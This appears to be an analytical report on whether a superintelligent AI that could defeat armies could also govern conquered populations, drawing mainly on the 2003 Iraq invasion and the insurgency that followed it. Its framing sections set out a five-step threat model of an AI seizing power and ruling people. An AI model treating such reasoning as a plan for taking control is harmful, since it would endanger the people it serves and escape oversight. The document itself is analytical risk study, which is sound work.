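# Defeating Armies and Controlling Populations: Would Superior Intelligence Help with Both?

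## Two tasks: defeating an army and governing a population

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003. Baghdad fell on 9 April, and on 1 May President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat. The war against the Iraqi army had lasted six weeks by then. American troops stayed for more than eight and a half years after that, until December 2011, to govern Iraq or to help a new Iraqi government do so.

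Strong states have often defeated an enemy army quickly and then failed to govern the population, and Iraq is the best-known recent case. Bush (2003) described the change of task in *Address to the Nation on Iraq From the U.S.S. Abraham Lincoln*, saying that the allies had prevailed in battle and were now "securing and reconstructing that country". Officials said he did not mean the speech as a formal end to hostilities, according to a Reuters report printed in Dawn. The U.S. Army's own history of the war (2019) describes how the invasion succeeded at first, but insurgent groups then emerged and the country slid toward civil war.

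The most powerful army in the world has destroyed a government in weeks and then failed to rule its people. Some writers on AI risk infer that an AI far more intelligent than any human might also win a war but be unable to govern the survivors. Whether that inference holds depends on what made the first task easy and the second hard.

### The terms

*Conventional victory* is the defeat of an enemy's organised armed forces, so that they can no longer hold territory or protect their government. *Control* is the continuing ability to make rules in a territory and enforce them on people who don't want them. An army can achieve victory without control, for example when the old government has fled and nobody is paying the police.

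The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book on violence in civil wars, says a government controls an area when its troops and administrators can move there safely by day and by night. Insurgents control an area when they shut the government out so thoroughly that it can neither collect taxes nor draft young men. Areas between these two extremes are contested. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, for instance, a garrison had nominal authority, but partisans came by night to raid and take reprisals.

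*Compliance* means obeying the rules, whether from belief, interest, habit or fear. It describes behaviour, so it can coexist with almost any opinion of the ruler. *FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* (2014), the U.S. Army and Marine Corps manual on insurgency, describes every population as living under some mixture of consent and coercion. Legitimacy, which it defines as a society's acceptance of an authority, reduces the resources needed to rule, because people who think a government is rightful mostly obey it unprompted. A government without legitimacy can rely only on coercion, which takes far more resources. Still, *FM 3-24* acknowledges that many states and insurgencies have used coercion to establish control effectively.

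*Occupation* is temporary rule of a territory by a foreign military power that does not claim it as its own. In *Occupational Hazards*, a comparison of 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, Edelstein (2004) distinguishes it from annexation, which makes the territory permanently part of the conqueror's state, and from colonialism, which may begin with no clear end in view. Edelstein argues that occupation is hard in large part because it is temporary. Both sides press for an early end, but creating enough stability to leave takes a long time. He excludes cases such as the German occupation of France in the Second World War, because Germany meant to keep France under its control. His findings therefore cover occupiers who intended to leave, and may not apply to a conqueror who means to stay.

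In this report, *insurgency* means an armed campaign against the ruling authority by fighters who hide among civilians. This definition focuses on method, which matters more than aim in a comparison with conventional war. Official definitions stress the aim. The US Army defines insurgency as organised violence and subversion meant to take, nullify or contest political control of a region. The US Government's *Guide to the Analysis of Insurgency* (2012) distinguishes insurgents from pure terrorists by their aim of controlling people or territory. *Counterinsurgency* is the military, police and political effort to defeat an insurgency.

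### Five differences

In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the chief of staff of the U.S. Army, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Within two days, as Edelstein recounts, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that it was not logical for the aftermath to need as many troops as the war. There are at least five reasons to treat governing a country as a separate job from fighting for it, rather than as the final stage of the fighting, as Rumsfeld's reply seems to.

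| | Defeating an army | Controlling a population |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Organised units, mostly uniformed and apart from civilians | Fighters hidden among residents who may help either side |
| Measure of success | Units destroyed, ground taken, government gone | Whether residents obey, and what their obedience costs |
| Feedback | Hours to weeks | Months to years, and easy to misread |
| Duration | Weeks, against a much weaker army | Often a decade or more |
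| Cooperation needed | Own forces, sometimes allies | Residents, local officials, local police |

An army in the field is hard to hide because its soldiers wear uniforms, its vehicles move in columns, and a front line usually separates it from the other side. Insurgents deliberately avoid all this, which makes them hard to tell from civilians. Kalyvas calls this the identification problem, and quotes an American officer patrolling an Afghan village: "Two out of 10 people here hate you and want to kill you." Kalyvas also cites a CIA estimate that fewer than one in a hundred of the nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the insurgents. Insurgents too struggle to identify their enemies, since any neighbour may be an informer, but the side in uniform suffers more from the problem.

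In a 2003 Hoover Institution essay, a critic of American war planning complained that the Pentagon treated the enemy as a set of targets rather than a group of people. Some of those people must be killed, captured or driven into hiding, the critic wrote, but the overwhelming majority have to be persuaded.

Success is harder to measure in governing a population than in defeating an army. A general fighting an army can count destroyed tanks and captured cities, and those counts show fairly directly whether he is winning. The U.S. Army warns that victory over an insurgency may be less clear, because it can depend less on beating the armed men than on whether people come to accept the institutions that govern them. More effort can even set a campaign back. EBSCO's *Army Field Manual 3-24 & Counter-Insurgency Warfare* lists the "paradoxes" in the manual's 2006 edition, one of which is that force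 sometimes becomes less effective the more of it soldiers use, for instance when they kill civilians. Historians also find success hard to judge afterwards. Edelstein points out that most occupations end in a mixture of success and failure, and that occupiers seldom leave before they can claim some success, so a tally of outcomes overstates how well they did unless it also counts the cost.

A commander usually knows within days whether an attack has succeeded. A ruler may wait months to learn whether a policy has worked, and the news may mislead. Kalyvas reproduces an account of Hiep Hoa, a Vietnamese village where a farmer could be at a communist rally at midnight and at the polls for a government election the next morning. The Vietcong reported that 90 per cent of the villagers had actively supported the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 per cent had voted,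 nearly all of them for anti-communists. Both reports may have been accurate about what the villagers did, but a superior in Hanoi or Saigon could not have learned from either one whom those villagers would shelter the following week.

Slow feedback does the most damage at the beginning. The US Government handbook ranks a government's early reaction, before the first attacks and just after them, as perhaps the most important influence on whether a movement grows into an insurgency. In those months the organisers work mostly underground, and officials tend to err by either dismissing the trouble as crime or cracking down so hard that they drive people toward the rebels. By the time officials can see which mistake they made, the movement may already have gained recruits.

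An insurgency often lasts more than a decade, according to the US Government. Edelstein found that occupations usually succeed only if they are long, but that over time the occupied population turns to nationalism and the occupying power loses patience. Long occupations can also fail, as he says the American occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic did in the early twentieth century. A long stay also multiplies the forces a state needs. The critic in the Hoover Institution essay calculated that keeping one unit on a peacekeeping mission for more than about six months ties up three: one on the mission, one recovering from it and one training for it. Conventional wars can also last for years when the armies are evenly matched, so the contrast in duration is between beating a much weaker army and governing its country.

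To beat an army, a state needs soldiers, supplies and perhaps allies, but it can usually do without help from the enemy's citizens. Afghanistan in 2001 was a partial exception, because Afghan militias, many of them bribed with CIA money, supplied most of the troops on the ground. To govern a population, a state needs local people to staff offices, join the police and report neighbors who make bombs. Berman, Felter and Shapiro (2018) argue in *Small Wars, Big Data* that the two sides are fighting mainly over such information, since what civilians choose to share can change the course of a campaign. An outside power also depends on the local government, and the U.S. Army concedes that outsiders can never fully make up for that government's incapacity or lack of will.

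Kalyvas accepts that control and cooperation each increase the other, but argues that during a war control has the stronger effect. Once one side holds an area firmly, people there tend to collaborate with it, whatever they preferred before. But full and permanent control of a country in civil war takes enormous military resources, which governments typically lack. If he is right, a ruler with enough force can produce the cooperation it needs without winning people's affection.

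### Two senses of "intelligence"

Soldiers use "intelligence" to mean what spies, satellites and informers supply, while people who worry about intelligent machines use it to mean the capacity to draw conclusions, plan, predict and persuade. Plainer names are *information*, for what a side has learned about the enemy, the terrain and the population, and *reasoning ability*, for the capacity to use it. Confusing the two leads people to overestimate AI in some cases and underestimate it in others.

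Before the Iraq war, American planners favoured a concept called Network-Centric Warfare. It was to link every sensor, commander and weapon electronically, so that American forces would know more about the battlefield than the enemy did and could strike sooner. Even if the United States had this advantage and still could not govern Iraq, it would not follow that intelligence is of little use for governing, or that a very intelligent machine would do no better. Sensors built to find tanks reveal little about who in a village plants bombs, so the Americans could know a lot about enemy forces and still lack the information they needed to govern. Their failure also doesn't show what a better reasoner would have done with the same facts. It might have foreseen the insurgency, chosen different policies, or known whom to ask.

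Skill at defeating an army does not guarantee skill at governing a population. A program could plan better than every human general and still be unable to identify which two villagers in ten are hostile. If nobody has collected that information and the neighbours will not talk, the program may have very little to reason from.

Reasoning ability and information can substitute for each other up to a point. A good detective needs fewer clues than a poor one, and a persuasive detective gets more witnesses to talk. The U.S. Air Force hoped to have both in what it called "predictive battlespace awareness", an ability to tell commanders what the enemy was most likely to do next. The critic in the Hoover Institution essay doubted that long-range sensors could deliver this, because an enemy often does not know how he will react until he is in the situation. A sufficiently good judge of character might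 still predict his reaction, but how often is an open question.

Whether a lesson about information also applies to reasoning ability depends on what was in short supply. A *bottleneck* is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. An occupier who lacks only the names of the bomb-makers gains a great deal from an informer, but gains from a clever analyst only if the analyst can work out the names from what is already known. If the occupier is short of police officers instead, neither may help much.

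### The argument in five steps

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The argument that such a machine might conquer people and yet fail to rule them runs like this:

1. A side can beat an army by finding its forces, outplanning its commanders and destroying what it finds.
2. Control of a population depends on presence, local cooperation and time.
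3. Reasoning ability adds more to defeating an army than to controlling a population.
4. A superintelligence would therefore win wars more easily than it would rule.
5. This limits the danger that a superintelligence poses.

Steps 3 and 4 are comparisons, so they could hold even if reasoning ability helps a ruler a great deal, as long as it helps a general more. A machine that found ruling harder than fighting might still manage both. The stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence could not rule, requires showing that shortages of presence, cooperation and time would limit it as they limited human occupiers. Step 5 also relies on the unstated assumption that an AI would have to rule people to do them great harm.

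The main test of the claim about beating armies (1) is the defeat of the Iraqi army in 2003. The result depends on how much of that defeat was due to American information and planning and how much to Iraqi weakness. There is far more evidence about what control depends on (2), including the insurgency that grew during the occupation of Iraq, the numbers of soldiers and police in past campaigns, the ways rulers have found insurgents and worked through local leaders, and how long conquered peoples stayed conquered.

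The comparison between the two tasks (3) is harder to test, since no superintelligence has attempted either. The closest evidence is what AI has so far contributed to military targeting and planning, and to policing and surveillance, but those gains come from a mix of better information and better reasoning. Whether a superintelligence would find ruling a population harder than defeating an army (4) also depends on whether it could persuade, watch or replace people in places where human occupiers ran short of staff. The claim about danger (5) depends on what an AI would need from humans, such as electricity, chips and repairs, and on whether it could get these without anyone's obedience.

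## How the Iraqi army was defeated in three weeks

The coalition that invaded Iraq had far fewer divisions than the army it beat. A division is a self-contained force of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers. One British, one Marine and two U.S. Army divisions did most of the ground fighting, according to the Hoover Institution essay. StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003), a column on a military news site, counts 23 Iraqi divisions. That count overstates Iraqi strength, because some units had lost more than half their men to desertion before any fighting reached them. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) puts the whole invading force at about 300,000 troops.

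That October, Stephen Biddle, a professor at the U.S. Army War College, told Congress that fewer than one in 2,300 coalition soldiers had been killed in action, or at most about 130 in a force of that size. His testimony appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The number of Iraqi deaths is much less certain, but it was in the thousands.

### From Kuwait to Baghdad

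The first strikes came on 20 March, Baghdad time (19 March in Washington). At the same House Armed Services Committee hearing, Andrew Krepinevich, who directed a defence think tank, compared the air campaign with that of the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition used 640 strike aircraft in 2003, down from about 1,600 in 1991. Nearly all of them could drop guided bombs, compared with a fifth in 1991, so the number of unguided bombs fell from 210,000 to 5,000. Krepinevich thought this precision let the United States attack Saddam Hussein's regime without attacking Iraq's infrastructure or people.

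The ground forces advanced from Kuwait toward Baghdad, about 500 kilometres away, without waiting for a long bombardment to finish. They moved in two main columns, with the Army's Third Infantry Division on the left and the Marines on the right. The British advanced on Basra, the main city of the south. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM*, a RAND Corporation history (Perry, Darilek and colleagues, 2015), divides the land campaign into a rapid advance until 25 March, a pause to consolidate until 31 March, and the seizure of Baghdad from 1 April.

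The pause followed several days of setbacks. The invaders had expected to fight tanks, but many regular soldiers went home, and the hardest resistance in the cities came from the Fedayeen and other paramilitaries, who attacked from pickup trucks with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. On 23 March Iraqi forces ambushed an Army maintenance company that had taken a wrong route into Nasiriyah. The Marine Corps Association's *Implications from Operation Iraqi Freedom for the Marine Corps* says press reports turned from very positive to very negative within days. The blog post *Quality or Speed?* repeats Biddle's later remark, reported in *Defense News*, that Iraqis had defended every city along the Army's route and that the Americans had to commit their reserve, the 101st and 82nd Airborne Divisions, to clear them.

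The British planned to surround Basra, strike a few targets and let the residents rise against the regime. The residents did not rise, and the city fell only after British armoured columns drove into the centre, where some tanks took seven to nine hits from rocket-propelled grenades.

The Third Infantry Division crossed the Euphrates near Baghdad on 2 April and reached the airport the next day. One of its brigades then made two armoured raids, which the soldiers called Thunder Runs, into the capital and killed an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 paramilitaries. The regime collapsed on 9 April.

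### The case for speed, precision and knowledge

Many officers and officials credited the coalition's low losses to three American strengths. Speed let the coalition reach places before the Iraqis could defend or destroy them, precision let a few aircraft do the work of many, and knowledge of the battlefield let the Americans decide where to move and strike. John Ferris, in *A New American Way of War?*, traces this view to a decade of American debate about a "revolution in military affairs", in which better information would change the nature of war.

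David Betz, a lecturer in war studies, put the case clearly in RSIS's *Winning the War in Iraq* (2003), a commentary published by a research institute in Singapore six weeks after Baghdad fell. He argued that victory no longer depends mainly on who has the larger force, but on who has the better picture of the battlefield. Betz compared the war to a game of chess in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only his own pieces. If an Iraqi unit moved, American sensors detected it and aircraft could destroy it within minutes. If it stayed put, aircraft wore it down more slowly. By 5 April, he wrote, air attack had reduced the Republican Guard's Medina Division to 18 per cent of its strength. (The Republican Guard was Iraq's better-equipped force, separate from the regular army.)

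Betz credited the coalition's discipline and training as well as its technology, and called Saddam "a military jackass". But he thought better Iraqi tactics would not have changed the outcome.

The explanation mattered because defence planners were acting on it. According to the U.S. Army history, the United States kept the invasion force small partly because of a belief in such a revolution, and the small force affected the occupation.

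### Biddle's study

Biddle led a War College team that tested this account against particular fights. The researchers conducted 176 interviews, many of them in April and May 2003, with participants on both sides, including captured Iraqi officers. They also walked some of the battlefields. Biddle asked what each explanation implied about events on the ground, then checked whether those events had occurred. For example, if speed saved the oil fields, there should be signs that the Iraqis were trying to destroy them and ran out of time.

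There were few signs that the Iraqis planned to destroy their oil fields. As Biddle told the House Armed Services Committee, the key part of the Rumailah field in the south had 250 wells, and when the Marines arrived on 21 March, the Iraqis had prepared 22 of them for demolition. The Iraqis set off nine, causing seven fires. They had not wired any pumping stations or pipelines. The Kirkuk field in the north stayed in Iraqi hands for more than three weeks, and nobody destroyed a single well there. Someone had piled dirt around several wells to protect them from the fighting. The oil would probably have survived a slower invasion too.

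Speed did not explain the collapse of the regular army either, since many soldiers deserted before the fighting reached them. One battalion of the 11th Infantry Division began with 520 soldiers. Ninety deserted before the bombing started, and only 150 remained when the commander surrendered, as he had planned to do all along. Near Najaf, 280 of the 400 soldiers in one unit left before they met any Americans. In some places the advancing troops passed whole brigades' worth of empty, undamaged armoured vehicles, so some of the losses in figures like the one for the Medina Division may be due to desertion rather than destruction. Speed may occasionally have stiffened Iraqi resistance. The maintenance company that drove into the ambush at Nasiriyah was tired and hurried, and several Marine officers believed that this small Iraqi success persuaded some soldiers to stay and fight when they had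 been about to desert.

There was a great deal of fighting at short range, in Nasiriyah, Najaf, Basra and Baghdad. This is the strongest evidence against the standard view that precision weapons and superior knowledge destroyed the Iraqi army at a distance. The Iraqis knew without satellites that the Americans were coming to Baghdad and would want the bridges on the way. Observers in civilian clothes walked up to coalition units, counted the vehicles and returned. Iraq therefore had enough armed men in the right places to inflict serious losses, but they failed to do so.

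Biddle attributes the defeat to how badly the Iraqis fought. They shot poorly, and they charged American tanks across open ground while mostly leaving the supply trucks alone. The regime kept its best units out of the cities, which offered the best defensive terrain, apparently because Saddam did not trust his own army there. At Objective Montgomery, a position near Baghdad, an American cavalry troop with seven tanks and six Bradley fighting vehicles defeated a full-strength Republican Guard battalion that had 20 tanks, 17 howitzers and about 100 infantry in positions prepared in advance.

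### Why technology punishes the unskilled

Biddle uses "skill" to mean techniques that reduce a force's exposure to enemy fire, such as cover and concealment, together with basic competence at shooting and maintaining equipment. Modern sensors and weapons are extremely good at destroying targets they can detect. Skilled defenders stay mostly hidden, so improvements in weapons hurt them only modestly, while unskilled defenders suffer the full effect.

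Suppose an army has 100 vehicles, and a new weapon raises the attacker's chance of destroying each exposed vehicle from 20 to 80 per cent. A careless defender who exposes 90 vehicles loses 18 to the old weapon and 72 to the new one. A careful defender who exposes 10 loses two to the old weapon and eight to the new one. The new weapon is four times as effective in both cases, but it destroys 54 more vehicles against the careless defender and only six more against the careful one.

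This makes the skill of the two sides matter more as technology improves. Biddle had made a similar argument about the Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), which held that neither American technology nor Iraqi weakness alone explained the outcome. He varied skill and technology separately in simulations of a tank battle from that war and found that the lopsided result depended on the two together. For 2003, he expected that modern equipment would have changed the result less than American levels of skill, because the Iraqis could not have used the equipment well.

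Comparison with other wars supports him. When American aircraft used the same weapons against both enemies in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, the Taliban's Afghan soldiers made poor use of cover and suffered heavily, while better-trained al-Qaeda fighters were much harder to find and kill. In mock urban battles at a California air base, Marine infantry took about 100 simulated casualties to defeat 160 defenders, which suggests what skilled defenders could have done in Baghdad.

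Biddle concludes only that Iraqi weaknesses *may* have been necessary for the coalition to win with so few casualties. He found no Iraqi unit in 2003 that used cover really well, so he could not compare skilled and unskilled Iraqis within the campaign, and the claim about what a better army would have done remains a counterfactual. According to StrategyPage's summary of the War College work, Iraq would have lost even without American technology, but coalition casualties would have been five to ten times higher.

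Other researchers reached a similar view of the Iraqis. A RAND (2007) monograph examines why their resistance was so weak, relying mainly on interviews and interrogations of senior Iraqi officials and officers. In the history by Perry and colleagues, the chapter on this question attributes the weakness to Saddam's strategic mistakes, forces shaped to prevent coups and, most decisively, poor morale. It also cites the coalition's overwhelming military advantage, which is compatible with Biddle's argument that American strength and Iraqi weakness worked together. Krepinevich went further, testifying that the German army of 1940 would have easily beaten the Iraqi army of 2003.

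### Objective Peach

The largest Iraqi counterattack of the war took place at Objective Peach, the American planners' name for a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres southwest of Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion had to capture and hold the bridge so that the rest of the division could cross.

The battalion took the bridge on 2 April. According to a participant's account in RealClearHistory, *How We Took Saddam and His Airport by Surprise* (2025), artillery fired ahead of the attack, smoke hid the river, and engineers went out in boats to remove the explosives from the bridge. Marcone told MIT Technology Review that he had received no information about who was defending it, "not how many troops, what units, what tanks, anything."

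That night Marcone put his battalion in a defensive position on the far bank and waited for reinforcements. The one useful report he received, from an intercepted communication, was that a single Iraqi brigade was moving south from the airport. At three in the morning, three brigades attacked from three directions with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers, artillery and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradleys. He won decisively and by daylight was preparing to move on the airport.

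A massed armoured force on the move is among the easiest targets for airborne sensors to find, and Marcone thought the Iraqis had done nothing special to hide. The Americans had hundreds of sensors over Iraq and 42 times the communications bandwidth of 1991, but much of what they collected never reached the front. The main system for sending images worked only when its antennas were stationary, and the columns seldom stopped. One brigade intelligence officer reported that his computers locked up for 10 to 12 hours at a time. In three cases, Iraqis attacked American vehicles that had halted to download information on Iraqi positions.

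Speed and knowledge were hindering each other, although the standard account treats them as complementary. The Marines' commander, General Conway, said much the same in an interview reprinted in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003*. He said that his intelligence was good but that the pace of the advance made it harder for subordinate units to get it.

MIT Technology Review attributes the victory at Peach to training, firepower, better equipment, air support and Iraqi incompetence. The article relies heavily on Marcone's own account, but RAND researchers found the same shortage of information among front-line commanders generally. Walter Perry, one of those researchers, called it a "digital divide": headquarters at division level and above had an adequate view of the battle, and the people doing the fighting had a terrible one. (The operations officer of Marcone's own division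 complained that the network failed him too.)

By contrast, another commander in the same division told Robert Scales, a retired general, that he had crossed the border knowing where virtually every tank of one Iraqi division was. This did him little good, because Fedayeen in pickups and on foot attacked him instead. He reached Baghdad with plenty of anti-tank rounds but almost no machine-gun ammunition. Special forces already inside the cities had better information, and told the approaching cavalry that the tanks were empty and the Fedayeen were waiting in ambush.

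### McMaster and the fog of war

H. R. McMaster, then an Army lieutenant colonel, finished a critique of American military planning two days before Baghdad fell. The plans, McMaster (2003), in *Crack in the Foundation*, argued, rested on an unfounded assumption that new technology would lift the fog of war and give commanders near-certainty. (Biddle was the paper's adviser, so the two men's arguments are not fully independent.)

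The Pentagon's term for this near-certainty was "dominant battlespace knowledge". One definition that McMaster quotes includes both awareness of everything in the area that bears on a decision and the ability to predict the enemy's next actions and the outcome of combat with very high confidence. Awareness is a matter of information, while prediction also takes reasoning ability. Planners tended to assume that enough awareness would produce the ability to predict.

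McMaster found a contradiction in the Pentagon's concept for future war. Its opening pages described enemies who were adaptive, hard to predict and likely to hide among civilians. Later pages treated the enemy as a "system of nodes and linkages" that the network would make visible, without explaining how the earlier difficulties had gone away. He warned that an army that plans on certainty may leave itself vulnerable when certainty is missing. He still praised the improvements in communication and tracking friendly units, and wanted the Pentagon to keep pursuing them without assuming certainty.

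Defenders of the networked force had a good answer to at least part of this. Arthur Cebrowski, who ran the Pentagon's transformation office, pointed to the air war, where more than half of the sorties took off without a target and received one in flight. During the sandstorm of late March, a radar plane found a Republican Guard unit on the move, and bombers attacked it while nobody on the ground could see. John Arquilla of the Naval Postgraduate School argued that the ground war in Iraq had not been a fair test, because the Army had passed its new information up and down an old chain of command, where every link added delay. In Afghanistan, small special forces teams had shared what they saw directly with each other and with pilots. One night, he said, a pilot noticed lights in the mountains, a nearby team identified a Taliban convoy, and aircraft soon destroyed it.

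Arquilla's reply is the better of the two because it explains failures like Peach instead of just citing successes alongside them. A network built to his design might well have warned Marcone. But a convoy on a mountain road is much easier to recognise than a fighter in civilian clothes, and sharing information faster does not reveal what an enemy will decide tomorrow, so McMaster's objection to promises of near-certainty still holds.

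### How much did intelligence win?

The causes of the victory multiplied one another's effects, so the credit cannot be divided into percentages. Information clearly helped the air campaign and the headquarters. It helped much less in the ground battles, and by 2003 the Americans may already have been getting most of the information their sensors could collect. Krepinevich reported that they had sent about 80 per cent of their aerial surveillance assets to the region, and that a study by the military's Joint Forces Command found that sending the rest would have added little. The better clues about the Fedayeen came from a few men on the ground.

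It is harder to tell how much reasoning ability contributed. American commanders planned a fast advance on two routes, adjusted when the enemy was not the one they had expected, and pressed on to the airport instead of resting. Some of Iraq's weaknesses came from poor reasoning, since Saddam made bad strategic choices, but a cleverer Saddam would still have had soldiers who shot poorly and did not want to die for him. Even his habit of keeping good troops away from the capital may have been a reasonable precaution for a dictator who feared a coup.

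Duncan Hunter, who chaired the congressional hearing, noted that chess players can always see the whole board and still lose. When both players can see everything, the better reasoner usually wins. In Betz's version of the game, one player also has a better view. Neither game resembles Peach, where Marcone could see hardly any of the enemy's forces but his own were strong enough to win anyway.

This complicates the first premise of the argument about AI, that finding an army comes before destroying it. At Peach the Americans destroyed a force they had not found, because they had trained crews, good tanks, aircraft overhead and an opponent who drove into the open. However well an AI planned, it would need an equivalent of those crews and tanks. Superior reasoning might matter more against a skilled army, which hides, if a good enough reasoner could work out where. The Iraqi defeat doesn't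 test this, because the Iraqis hid too badly.

The war is also weaker evidence than it first appears for the third premise, that reasoning helps more with armies than with populations. If American information and planning did not decide the invasion, the quick victory and failed occupation do not show that intelligence succeeds at defeating armies but fails at controlling populations. They may show only that this is true of firepower and training.

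## How the occupation of Iraq produced an insurgency

In the first days of the invasion British commandos captured Umm Qasr, the port that handled 60 per cent of Iraq's imports under the UN oil-for-food programme. An American aid team inspected it on 27 March and found it run-down but workable, with two spare generators and 24 grain silos. By 2 April more than 200 residents had carried off everything they could move, including a forklift, and the soldiers at the port said there were too few of them to stop it. This was the first major looting of the war, according to *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history of the reconstruction by the American government's special inspector general for Iraq (SIGIR). Within a week people were looting Baghdad too.

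### The collapse of the state

Looters in Baghdad emptied the ministries, pulled the wiring and most of the plumbing out of the walls, and set the buildings on fire. Jay Garner, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's office for postwar Iraq, arrived on 21 April with advisers to help the ministries restart, but several of the advisers no longer had a ministry to work with. Electricity output had fallen from 4,075 megawatts before the invasion to 711, and oil production was falling from 2.58 million barrels a day to 0.3 million. SIGIR counts 1.3 million Iraqi soldiers and police before the war and between 7,000 and 9,000 afterwards.

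Bombing and years of neglect explain part of this. SIGIR separates the causes of damage to the oil industry: the war did a third of it, and looting did the other two-thirds, which cost $943 million.

American commanders had about 25,000 soldiers in a city of six million, and orders to keep moving north in search of weapons of mass destruction, which did not exist. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, could have declared martial law and told his men to shoot looters on sight, but he refused because many of them were women and children. The occupiers also had no good way to communicate with residents, and for days nobody announced a curfew or called the electricity and water workers back. Laith Kubba, a prominent Iraqi exile, pointed out that Iraqis were used to coups and knew to turn on the radio and wait for such instructions.

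Guards usually stopped the looting. American troops protected the Oil Ministry, which escaped major damage and reopened on 2 May, before the other ministries. A Shi'ite militia guarded 11 of Baghdad's 33 hospitals, and all 11 survived intact, while looters stripped unprotected hospitals. At the Basra refinery, 30 engineers blocked the gates with heavy machinery. These cases are good evidence that the occupiers could have prevented much of the destruction, although the guards may have picked buildings that were easy to hold.

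It is harder to show that the looting caused the insurgency, and the clearest link is ammunition. Planners had counted on Iraqi forces to guard hundreds of arms depots, but those forces had gone home, and looters took thousands of tons of munitions. SIGIR has no doubt that insurgents later used some of them in roadside bombs. But Perry and colleagues, in the RAND history, report that Saddam had already armed Baathist and tribal loyalists, scattered his stockpiles, released criminals from prison and invited foreign fighters into the country. They think these steps gave the insurgency its initial impetus but did not create it. The insurgents would therefore have had weapons even if the Americans had guarded every depot.

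A second link is political. The U.S. Army history argues that Sunni resistance groups, Shi'ite militants, jihadists and Iran all moved into the gap left by the fallen state. That fits the story of the hospitals, where a militia provided the protection that the Americans did not. The number of recruits it gained that way is unknown.

### What the planners had assumed

Washington had expected to take over a working state. *The Coalition Provisional Authority's Experience with Governance in Iraq* (Ward 2005) describes a plan to remove Saddam and quickly organise a replacement government while the existing bureaucracy kept running the country. Bush approved a version of this plan on 10 March 2003. If the ministries survived, the occupation could be short and cheap. In April, the head of the American aid agency predicted that rebuilding Iraq would cost American taxpayers $1.7 billion. The Army's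 engineers had estimated before the war that it would cost about $35 billion, even if the fighting did only moderate damage.

The Third Infantry Division complained afterwards that there had been "no plan for oversight and reconstruction". Perry and colleagues disagree, at least about the military side. They found several plans, one of which had gone through 15 revisions by mid-March. But the planners did not work out what forces the aftermath would require, and nobody made them defend their assumptions.

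In February 2003 McKiernan's planning staff ran war games to look for weaknesses in the invasion plan. They concluded that the invasion would break every mechanism the regime used to control the country, and that the most dangerous period would come just after the collapse. They expected terrorists to enter the country, crime to rise and former members of the regime to cause trouble, and they wanted to decide in advance which borders and key sites to secure. The staff briefed McKiernan, but he would not change the plan, and none of them was willing to raise the matter again. He let them write a follow-on plan, and they released the final draft on 12 April, three days after Baghdad fell.

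When even these planners calculated how many brigades it would take to keep order, they mistakenly assumed that Iraq would still have an effective local police force. Perry and colleagues write that no one anticipated its absence. Yet the same staff had just predicted that all the regime's instruments of control would break, and the police were one of them. They could have noticed the contradiction without gathering more information.

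The Joint Chiefs had set up a second group, Task Force IV, to plan for postwar Iraq. On 21 February it sent ten policy questions up the chain of command, including what to do with the Iraqi army and who would screen officials for government jobs. It got no answers. Perry and colleagues blame weak coordination between departments and a military education devoted almost wholly to winning battles. SIGIR puts more emphasis on rivalry between the State and Defense departments, and describes Garner shuttling among four separate groups of postwar planners in Kuwait and Qatar.

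U.S. commanders kept planning for a quick exit after Iraq's ministries had collapsed. On 16 April, while Baghdad was still burning, General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, told his subordinates to prepare to take most of their forces out of Iraq by September, according to CBS News' *Army: Iraq Occupation Was Understaffed*. The article summarizes *On Point II*, the U.S. Army's study of the 18 months after Saddam's fall, which the Army says it had not really expected to write. According to SIGIR, Franks planned an even faster exit, with fewer than 30,000 troops left by 1 August.

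### Orders 1 and 2

L. Paul Bremer, a former ambassador, landed in Baghdad on 12 May to run the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which replaced Garner's office and governed Iraq for the next year. According to a RAND study of the CPA, he held full executive, legislative and judicial powers, and his instructions from Washington were "quite general".

Bremer's first regulation, on 16 May, made the CPA the occupying authority for an undefined period. Less than three weeks earlier, Garner had met with more than 200 Iraqi leaders, who resolved to form an interim government at their next meeting. Bremer stopped that process. Ali Allawi, an exile who later served as a minister, said the change "completely flabbergasted" many Iraqis. Iraqis learned from this decision that they were under foreign rule, though historians give it less attention than the two orders that followed.

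Order 1, which Bremer signed the same day, barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public employment. It also dismissed any full party member in the top three layers of management at a ministry, university, hospital or state company. American intelligence analysts estimated that the top four ranks held about 20,000 people, or one per cent of the party's two million members. That figure excludes managers dismissed as ordinary full members, and some later estimates of the total run as high as 100,000.

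Garner and the CIA's station chief in Baghdad both urged Bremer to soften the order, but he told them he had his instructions. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who took command of coalition forces that summer, later said the order removed anyone with experience and shut down or crippled the justice system, schools and hospitals. Sanchez could see the damage firsthand, though looters and absent staff had crippled many of the same offices before Bremer arrived. It is less certain how much the order contributed to the insurgency. Most of those it dismissed were Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's state, and some Sunnis called it "de-Sunnification". Samir Sumaida'ie, a Sunni who became interior minister, blamed it for a backlash among people who had joined the party only to survive.

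A week later, Order 2 abolished the army, the Republican Guard, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. SIGIR estimates that it left about 500,000 men without work. Frank Miller, the White House official who coordinated Iraq policy, spoke of 300,000 men with guns.

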